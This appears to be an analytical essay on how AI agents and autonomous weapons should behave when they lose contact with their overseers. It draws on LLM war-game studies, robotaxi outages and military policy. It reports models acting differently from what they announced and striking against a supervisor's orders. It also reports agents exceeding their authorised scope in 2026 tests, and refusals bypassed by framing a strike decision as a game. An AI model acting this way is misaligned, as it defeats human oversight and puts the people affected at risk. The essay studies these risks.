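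The models' announcements and explanations did not reliably match their actions. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions. GPT-5.2 described a campaign of several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An agent could similarly repeat its commander's intent accurately and still act outside it.

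### Comparisons with human players

Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six recent models with groups of American MBA students in four exercises, including a crisis over Taiwan and a dispute over Greenland. The models and students received the same briefings and chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Three of the exercises had a second round, in which the range fell to 16 to 33 per cent. Each list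 had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, and so did the students, who were in the middle of the range. The scenarios may therefore explain part of the increase. The models mostly cited stability and cooperation to justify their choices, even as those choices grew harsher. A classroom exercise cannot show what officials would do with lives at stake, but it suggests that a model's agreement with people early in a crisis is a poor guide to its later choices.

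### How much the rules and prompts decide

Payne's rules rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The scenarios also encouraged it, and one Claude leader justified pressing its advantage by citing the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". No model chose any of the eight concession options, which may reflect the scoring as much as the models' tendencies.

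The accident rule is another problem. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the game forced models to escalate 46 times, and that Payne's totals count these moves as the models' own. These forced moves made up about 7 per cent of all choices in the tournament. The game's accidents could only cause escalation, but in a real crisis a fault can also stop an order from arriving.

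Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these games produce data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They think models escalate partly because of their training data, in which the classic texts on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and few writers explain how to accept defeat. Their objection matters less here, because a designer choosing what an AI agent should do when it receives no messages needs to know how the model behaves. But if the models are imitating books about nuclear strategy, the results may not carry over to an agent that guards a warehouse or flies a survey drone.

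Small changes in wording can alter the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Newer models are still sensitive to the prompt. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion. The study counts harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so this result is weak evidence about violence.

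The studies are also small. If an agent stays within its limits in all ten runs, its true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 26 per cent. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, which is consistent with a rate of up to 19 per cent. Developers have since replaced the models Rivera and Payne tested, and the newer ones may behave better or worse.

None of the models had anything real to lose. Rivera and colleagues first told their agents that their actions would have real consequences, then told them that it was only a simulation. The average escalation score did not change significantly, so it is unclear whether the models took either statement seriously.

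### Games without messages

Two studies varied whether agents could communicate. One of Rivera's extra tests removed messages from the game, with ten runs each for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0. The average escalation score did not change significantly, but the agents still learned every day what the others had done.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on pairs of agents that repeatedly played four simple two-player games. Agents switched between actions 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them, and pairs that could talk also scored more. Messages reduced switching least in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating but a lone hunter fails. When agents can't talk, frequent switching makes them harder to predict and missed coordination more likely. The games had no violent option, so the result doesn't show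 that silence makes agents more violent.

In both studies, the agents without messages had none from the start, and they had no earlier agreement to rely on or order that might have lapsed. Payne's leaders could announce their intentions on every turn of every game. None of these experiments gave an agent a superior and then cut off contact partway through, so none measured whether agents escalate more once nobody can reach them.

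The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study of 12 models, summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), in which simulated agents launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer. If an agent ignores an order it has received, there is little reason to trust it to follow one it can only infer.

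The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would give an agent a goal, a set of limits and a superior who must approve serious actions. The link to the superior would work throughout some games, fail without warning in others, and fail shortly before a deadline in the rest. After some of the failures, the superior would cancel the order without the agent knowing. Researchers would count how often the agent exceeded its limits and how often it held back when its superior would have wanted it to act. The second count is needed because an agent that never acted would score perfectly on the first.

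### Refusing a carry-on default or limiting it

Some readers of this evidence would not let AI agents carry on by default when communication fails. Models that looked restrained in one setting used nuclear weapons in another, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no current method can verify that a model will avoid catastrophic escalation. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is handing a chatbot control of missiles, but that models already advise human strategists. A person can reject a model's bad advice, but an agent that carries on by default acts without that check just when its information is getting old.

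Beyond the war games, developers and government testers also reported during 2026 that agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* and The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* describe such cases. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

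On this view, an agent that receives no reply should finish only what a person has already approved, and its harness should hold or refuse everything else.

Elbaum and Panter think that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt more than halved the escalation score. They are discussing models that suggest options to officials, so their argument only indirectly supports a default of carrying on. A better argument for that default is that most agents have much narrower jobs than the leaders in these games, who had rival nations to outdo and nuclear weapons to use. When Rivera's team removed the nations' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer severe actions. An agent whose only job is to finish a survey or keep a backup running has less reason to escalate and fewer ways to do it.

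Limits work better when they remove an option than when they discourage it. In Rivera's game, a nation without nuclear weapons could not launch a nuclear strike. But nations could acquire nuclear weapons, which made a strike possible. A limit that an agent can lift by itself gives little protection during a long loss of communication.

The threshold calculation shows how much such limits matter. Suppose carrying on through a silence is right nine times in ten, and that wrongly carrying on and wrongly stopping each do 10 units of harm. The expected loss is then 1 unit from carrying on and 9 from stopping. If the agent also sometimes exceeds its limits when it carries on, doing 1,000 units of harm each time, carrying on becomes the worse default once this happens in more than 0.8 per cent of silences. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower, testers would need about 370 runs without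 a violation.

If the agent's tools could do at most 100 units of harm, it could exceed its limits in up to 8 per cent of silences before stopping became the better default, and 36 test runs without a violation would be enough evidence that it stays below that rate. Narrowing the agent's tools therefore makes it both safer and easier to test a default of carrying on. The tests would have to include deadlines and lost connections, because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed so much under time pressure. Testers would also have to check separately that the agent cannot get around the cap on harm, and the incidents of 2026 are good reason to check thoroughly.

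## What happens when many agents share one default

Even if each agent wrongly acts on a silence only one time in a hundred, when 100 such agents lose contact at once and err independently, the chance that all of them correctly hold back is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. There is therefore about a 63 per cent chance that at least one wrongly acts. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply the same formula to a single AI system doing a 100-step task. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes without an error only 36.6 per cent of the time.

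| Number of agents | Chance that at least one wrongly acts, if each errs 1 time in 100 | If each errs 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 100 agents errs at 1 per cent, each agent may err only about once in 10,000 silences. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without an error to be 95 per cent confident that an agent's error rate is that low.

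The size of the group matters most when one agent can do the harm alone. If 100 survey drones each fly home needlessly one time in a hundred, their operator loses 1 per cent of the flights, the same share as with a single drone. But if any one of 100 officers can start a war by mistake, the risk of war is greater than it would be with a single officer.

### The unilateralist's curse

The problem remains even when every agent has good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the best outcome and can each act on behalf of the whole group. In one example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air and disagree about whether to publish the discovery. If each scientist acts on their own estimate of the benefits, the most optimistic one decides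 for all of them. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody's estimate is badly wrong.

Suppose five posts guard a bridge, and any one of them can blow it up to stop an enemy column. There is a 50 per cent chance that the enemy is coming, and each post reads the signs correctly 80 per cent of the time. Wrongly destroying the bridge is as bad as wrongly leaving it standing. The table shows how often the group makes a mistake.

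| Rule agreed beforehand | Posts err independently | Posts all err together |
|---|---|---|
| One post, chosen in advance, decides | 20% | 20% |
| Any post that sees signs of the enemy acts | 34% | 20% |
| Each post that sees signs acts with a probability of 44% | 24% | 22% |
| A majority decides | 6% | 20% |
| All five must agree | 34% | 20% |

When five posts err independently, letting each act on its own judgement works worse than letting one post decide for all. A majority vote works much better, but the posts can vote only while they are in contact.

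A post that sees signs of the enemy could reason that its decision matters only if the other four hold back. If those four would have acted on seeing any signs, they must have seen none, and the probability that the enemy is coming falls from 80 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, so the post holds back. But if every post reasons this way, nobody acts even when all five see signs. If the posts must all follow the same rule and cannot talk, the best compromise is for each post that sees signs to act 44 per cent of the time.

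Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When any member of a group can act alone, each should become less likely to do so, enough that the group would not be expected to act too often. Members who can talk might decide together. Those who cannot might consider what they can infer from the others' inaction, or defer to a majority, a lottery or an existing authority. The principle also applies when any one member can block an action, because a large group then acts too rarely.

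The paper acknowledges the objection that dissidents who defied most of their contemporaries started much of what people now regard as progress. The principle also restrains only those who accept it, so the least careful members may still act. A third difficulty arises only when communication is lost. The inaction of the other posts is evidence against acting only if they looked and decided to hold back. If the enemy has already overrun them, their silence may instead be a reason to act, and the last post should not defer to it.

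Some groups should keep their bias towards inaction. If wrongly destroying the bridge were 99 times as harmful as wrongly leaving it, requiring all five posts to agree would have an expected loss of about 0.35, compared with 2.9 for a majority vote. This is why vetoes like the one on the Soviet submarine B-59 make sense.

### Copies that make the same mistake

AI agents that run copies of one model are closer to the right-hand column of the bridge table. Given the same evidence, they tend to misread it in the same way, which helps them act together but makes a second opinion from another copy much less useful.

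Patel and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI agents, propose that five models carry out each step and vote on the result. By their calculation, voting cuts an error rate of 5 per cent to 0.11 per cent if the models err independently. If a fifth of each model's errors instead came from a cause that affects all five, such as a misleading document, the vote would go wrong about 1.1 per cent of the time. Adding more voters could not bring the rate below 1 per cent, because the shared errors would remain.

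Patel and colleagues argue that random sampling makes a model's repeated answers effectively independent, and they also mix models from different companies. Evidence on exam-style questions suggests that mixing helps less than they assume. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random errors on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models with the same maker or design tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed.

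Li's tests with requests delivered twice more closely resemble the problem of silence. All five models in the earlier table duplicated the action in about three-quarters of those trials, so a vote among them would have caught few of these errors, and better evidence would have helped more than additional voters.

Agents that start with different errors can also end up sharing one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which similar models fail on the same input, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors. Having agents vote before they see each other's answers reduces the second problem but not the first. Their report is a guide to analysing such risks and doesn't estimate how common they are.

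### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car that was unsure would sometimes ask Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it could go and wait for the answer, which is a cautious default for a single car.

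Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Suppose 800 cars share a staff that can answer 100 requests a minute. If each car asks once for every ten minutes of driving, about 80 requests arrive each minute and the staff can keep up. If a blackout makes each car ask after every four minutes of driving, the staff would have to answer 200 a minute. Since they can answer only 100, a queue forms, and each car gets an answer about every eight minutes and stands still for half that time. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

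Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Not all the stops were at dark lights, and some were due to ordinary congestion. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the others, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

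*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold, so the overload affected the people trying to clear the cars as well as the cars. One car was blocking firefighters at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge Waymo described, so the queue cannot explain every incident.

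Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo's filing does not mention this as a cause. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars waited as Waymo intended, but the company had not limited how many could wait at once. They also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that staff may need to free blocked cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

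### The stalled robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on busy roads in Wuhan. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, partly because they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries. Accounts differ on whether other cars hit the stopped ones.

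The cause is still uncertain. Police blamed a "system failure", and customer service told one passenger it was a network fault. A July 2026 column on the Chinese news site iFeng states, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were, as their fallback required. Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, a Vietnamese report, puts the number of cars at about 200 and cites an unnamed source who said a Baidu engineer had ordered them to stop to collect data. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause in early September, when FintecDaily (2026) reported that the service had partly restarted in Wuhan's outer districts.

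If the column is right, the cars all stopped because they had the same fallback and lost the same connection. If the Vietnamese report is right, they stopped because they were ordered to, not because they lost contact. In that case, a better fallback would not have helped, but a limit on how many cars one command can stop would have.

Chinese regulators suspended new robotaxi permits in April. They gradually resumed issuing them after an industry-wide safety review, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The iFeng column describes a draft national standard that would require a self-driving system to handle poor communications or the loss of remote help by itself. The standard would remove the dependence on the cloud, but cars with identical software could still all choose the same bad place to stop.

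### Spreading out the response

The simplest remedy is to keep agents from reacting at the same time. After suspending its service, Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic. Database servers that vote for a leader often wait a random time before becoming candidates, so that one usually does so before the rest.

Random waits work less well in large groups. Suppose 100 agents each wait a random time of up to 100 seconds before taking over an exclusive job, and an announcement takes one second to reach the others. About 63 per cent of the time, a second agent starts before it hears from the first. Raising the maximum wait to 33 minutes cuts this to about 5 per cent. The first of the 100 agents then starts after about 20 seconds on average, but a sole surviving agent would wait about 16 minutes on average. If a jammer blocks the announcements,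 every agent eventually takes the job.

Designers can also give agents different fallbacks or different software. Suppose each version of a program has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a given silence, and all agents running that version make the same mistake. If 100 agents share one version, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 err together. If they are split evenly among ten versions that fail independently, the chance that all 100 err is negligible, but the chance that at least ten err is about 10 per cent. The average number of mistaken agents is the same in both cases. Variety therefore suits a taxi fleet, where the main danger is that every car stops at once, but not a missile force, where one mistaken launch is a disaster. With more variety, engineers also have more versions to test, and agents find it harder to predict what a silent one will do.

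### Limiting requests and authority

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there no longer need to ask about each dark light, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One notice replaces hundreds of requests, but nobody checks the individual crossings, and a mistaken notice would mislead every car in the region at once.

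A fleet could also cap the queue. Once the expected wait passed, say, 30 seconds, a car would stop asking and either take its turn at the intersection or pull over before reaching it. Cars would need to choose before blocking the road, and parking spaces might run out. San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet size, since a staff that can rescue ten cars may be overwhelmed by a hundred.

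When a single wrong action would do great harm, designers can limit how many agents may act during a silence. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly acting, authorising only five of 100 agents cuts the chance of at least one wrong action from 63 to about 5 per cent. If each agent has an even chance of surviving an attack, all five will be lost about 3 per cent of the time, leaving no authorised agent to respond. Authorising only one agent would cut the chance of a wrong action to 1 per cent but raise the chance of having no authorised agent left to 50 per cent. Designers have to name the five before contact fails, because cut-off agents cannot count how many others have acted.

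Requiring two agents to agree reduces mistakes further, but the pairs need to be fixed in advance. If any two of the 100 could act together, two or more would make a mistake during the same silence about 26 per cent of the time. With 50 fixed pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair make a mistake falls to about 0.5 per cent. Paired agents must still be able to reach each other, perhaps by sharing a bunker or a cable, and a pair that loses one member can no longer act. If both are copies of one model reading the same sensor, the second adds almost no protection.

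## What states require of weapons that lose contact

Waymo could decide for itself what its cars would do when nobody answered them, but armies must follow government rules for the weapons they buy. One of the most detailed public rules for weapons that lose contact is a US Defense Department directive. It binds the armed forces, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### The American rule of 2012

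The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input.

The directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that a weapon with a degraded or lost link would not choose and attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The weapon did not have to turn back, so a drone could still finish its attack on a tank that its operator had chosen before the link failed, as drones with last-stage guidance do.

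The sentence's place in the directive made it a condition for ordinary approval, though it looks like a ban. A weapon outside the listed categories needed the consent of the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. On a close reading, these officials could have approved a drone that hunted for new targets after losing contact.

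### The 2023 version

The Department of Defense dropped the sentence on lost communications when it reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023, so designers now have to work out the rule from the definitions. A drone that selects its own targets while out of contact has an autonomous mode, and the new text expressly requires senior review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the review by arguing that a person flies the drone most of the time.

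| What a drone does after losing contact | Approval needed under the 2012 text | Approval needed under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Returns without attacking | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Finishes an attack on a tank its operator chose | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Attacks tanks in a particular formation its operator chose | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Attacks any tank of a certain model that it finds | Senior, because the design breaks the rule on lost communications | Senior, because the drone has an autonomous mode |

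The last two rows differ because the 2023 glossary counts a particular formation, but not a general type of vehicle, as a target an operator can select.

On paper, the same drones still go to senior review, but the rules for designers on lost communication have changed. The 2012 text required them to plan for a broken link and specified what the weapon must not do when the link broke. The 2023 text defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to attack only selected targets. It covers broken links only through general duties to test the weapon and reduce failures, so a designer who overlooks them no longer breaks a specific instruction.

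The 2023 version is stricter about when an attack must end. The 2012 text required a weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander intended, and the 2023 text adds a geographic area and other relevant constraints. For example, a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has only a one-hour limit could strike anywhere within 100 kilometres, an area of about 31,400 square kilometres. If it must also stay within 5 kilometres of a given point, the area shrinks to about 79 square kilometres.

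The Pentagon requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits to end the attack or "obtain" new input from an operator. The 2012 version of the rule said "seek". The Pentagon probably meant the same thing by both words, but a weapon that has lost contact can seek input without obtaining it.

These limits work like a lease, in that a weapon that loses contact keeps its permission until the time runs out or it reaches the boundary. The directive sets no maximum for the time or the area, so the protection depends on how strictly the commander limits them.

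The Pentagon also does not regard inaction as the safe answer to every failure. Its definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing and degraded communications. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". In the threshold calculation, the department therefore treats H, the harm from wrongly acting, as finite. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the officials who review each weapon must decide what is acceptable.

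Some weapons are exempt from that review, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, aim only at equipment and have an operator supervising them. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and to networked weapons located away from the base they protect. The supervising operator must be able to stop an attack even when the weapon fails. If an enemy jams the link to a distant operator, only something built into the weapon, such as an automatic stop, could meet that requirement, and the directive does not specify one.

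Both versions let the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review in urgent cases. Neither covers offensive software, so the directive does not apply to an AI agent that attacks computer networks, even if it loses contact with its operators.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains no instruction on lost communications. Two of its aims could conflict when a weapon loses contact. AI systems must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them, and the armed forces must make sure that no adversary can disable an AI system they depend on. An adversary can disable a drone that stops when jammed, but if the drone carries on, nobody can correct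 it.

By early December 2026, no text of the update was public, and no news report said the Pentagon had issued one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the work without publishing it. It had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That doctrine describes a future shift from people starting each action to AI starting actions while people monitor them. It says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

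Pentagon officials describe current policy more cautiously than the directive does. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not contain that phrase. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could exercise by choosing the area and time before launch. The two standards lead to opposite results for a weapon that has lost contact, because an operator can no longer be in the loop but a commander could have exercised judgment before launch.

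On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that the command is to begin work by 1 October 2027 and that creating it requires authorisation by law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* disagrees, saying the president could set up the command himself but might need Congress for the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants.

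The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, so it would apply to this one too. But any weakness in the directive would be more serious with more weapons.

### Britain, NATO and China

British policy comes close to the American position. A 2022 Ministry of Defence paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts either supervision during the attack or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. A British weapon with preset limits could keep operating within them after its link failed.

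NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, includes a principle of governability that calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's AI principles contain nearly the same requirement. Neither specifies whether the shutoff must work without a communications link, which it would have to do to be useful when contact is lost.

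China has told the Geneva talks that it would ban some autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. Its 2022 paper describes an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, has no human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, strikes indiscriminately and evolves by itself in ways people do not expect. The paper appears to require all five features together. It describes acceptable weapons as those people can suspend at any time. A drone that carries on after losing its link fits neither description, because people cannot suspend it, yet it may strike accurately and never learn anything new. These diplomatic statements don't show how China programs its own drones to respond to a lost link.

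### The Geneva talks

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its expert group has worked for years on the elements of a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A drone that finds and attacks targets on its own only after losing contact with its operator would seem to qualify, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do. Later versions of this provisional draft may differ.

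The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should, where necessary, limit the targets a weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits, like the American ones, apply whether or not the weapon is still in contact.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair said, according to a United Nations transcript. According to another transcript, Turkey then said for the record that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. If other states accept this reading, decisions that people make before launch could be enough for a weapon to meet the standard.

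The treaty's review conference in November had to decide what to do with this work. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules quickly, but that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, according to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* in Banner and Backbone, a newsletter that draws on several news agencies and papers. Diplomats blamed Russia's procedural objections when some formal sessions were cancelled.

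On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, after some countries refused the word "negotiate". The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution, approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

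Decisions under the convention need every member's agreement, so a single state can block a rule on lost contact. States that want one sooner would have to write it into their own law or make a treaty outside the Geneva process. Governments made such treaties in Ottawa in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines and in Oslo in 2008 to ban cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China did not join either one.

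### Who decides on nuclear use

Nuclear powers have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over drones. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

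The promises are political, and no inspector can check the software in another country's command system. The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further by forbidding the US military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS.

These pledges would not affect most of the Cold War arrangements for when leaders could not be reached, because those arrangements relied on people, such as a general with Eisenhower's authority, a British submarine commander, or the duty officers who ran Perimeter.

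An automatic launch system is harder to classify under the pledge by Biden and Xi. Its supporters could argue that a president makes the decision to launch when he approves the instructions in advance. The American wording of 2022 leaves less room for this argument, because it requires a person to take part in carrying out the decision as well as making it. A pledge that covered lost contact would need to state whether a decision made before the attack is enough, and who must still be alive to confirm it.

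### A fixed default or commanders' discretion

People who want the default fixed in law point out how easily policy changes. The Pentagon dropped its sentence on lost communications when it reissued its directive, which took only the deputy secretary's signature, and the same official can waive the review that remains. Changing a law would require a vote. The Senate's draft bill would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, but it doesn't define that phrase, so it would not settle what a weapon does when it loses contact.

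A fixed default is also easier to test. Engineers can cut a drone's link a few hundred times near targets that nobody selected and count how often it attacks, but they cannot use such a count to measure whether human judgement was "appropriate".

Senior review depends on officials having enough time and knowledge. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The audit did not examine reviews under Directive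 3000.09, so it is only indirect evidence that those reviews may not be thorough.

The Red Cross wants the strictest limits where a mistake would do the most harm. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objectives that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a house that soldiers are using.

Those who prefer discretion reply that one rule cannot suit every battlefield. If destroying a civilian vehicle is 20 times as harmful as letting an enemy one escape, a weapon should attack only when the chance that its target is military is above about 95 per cent. Software that recognises warships in a closed stretch of sea might reach that level, while software that recognises lorries on a road probably would not. A law that forbade both attacks would needlessly rule out the one on warships.

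They also argue that rules written today will not fit next year's weapons. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Horowitz said his office had written the 2023 text so that it could adapt to new technology, though he also thought it would be useful for Congress to put human decisions on the use of force into law.

Hegseth's September 2026 memo on defences against drones also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If a Pentagon office has not answered a request for approval within 30 days, the memo requires the requester to notify the secretary's front office, so silence counts as neither approval nor refusal.

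The usual military objection to fixed defaults is that an enemy will exploit them by jamming. This objection is strong against a rule that sends drones home, but much weaker against the 2012 rule. A jammed drone could still destroy the vehicle its operator had chosen, so the enemy gained little by jamming after that choice. The rule prevented only attacks on targets that a drone might have found by itself after the link failed, when no person could correct it.

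The 2012 arrangement probably combined the two positions better than its successor does. It set a default that every designer could read and let senior officials approve exceptions. If Congress put that default into law and kept the exceptions, a commander who needed a ship-hunting weapon could still ask for one. Officials would have to approve what the weapon does if it loses contact before anyone built it, and after a mistaken attack, investigators could find out who had approved that behavior.
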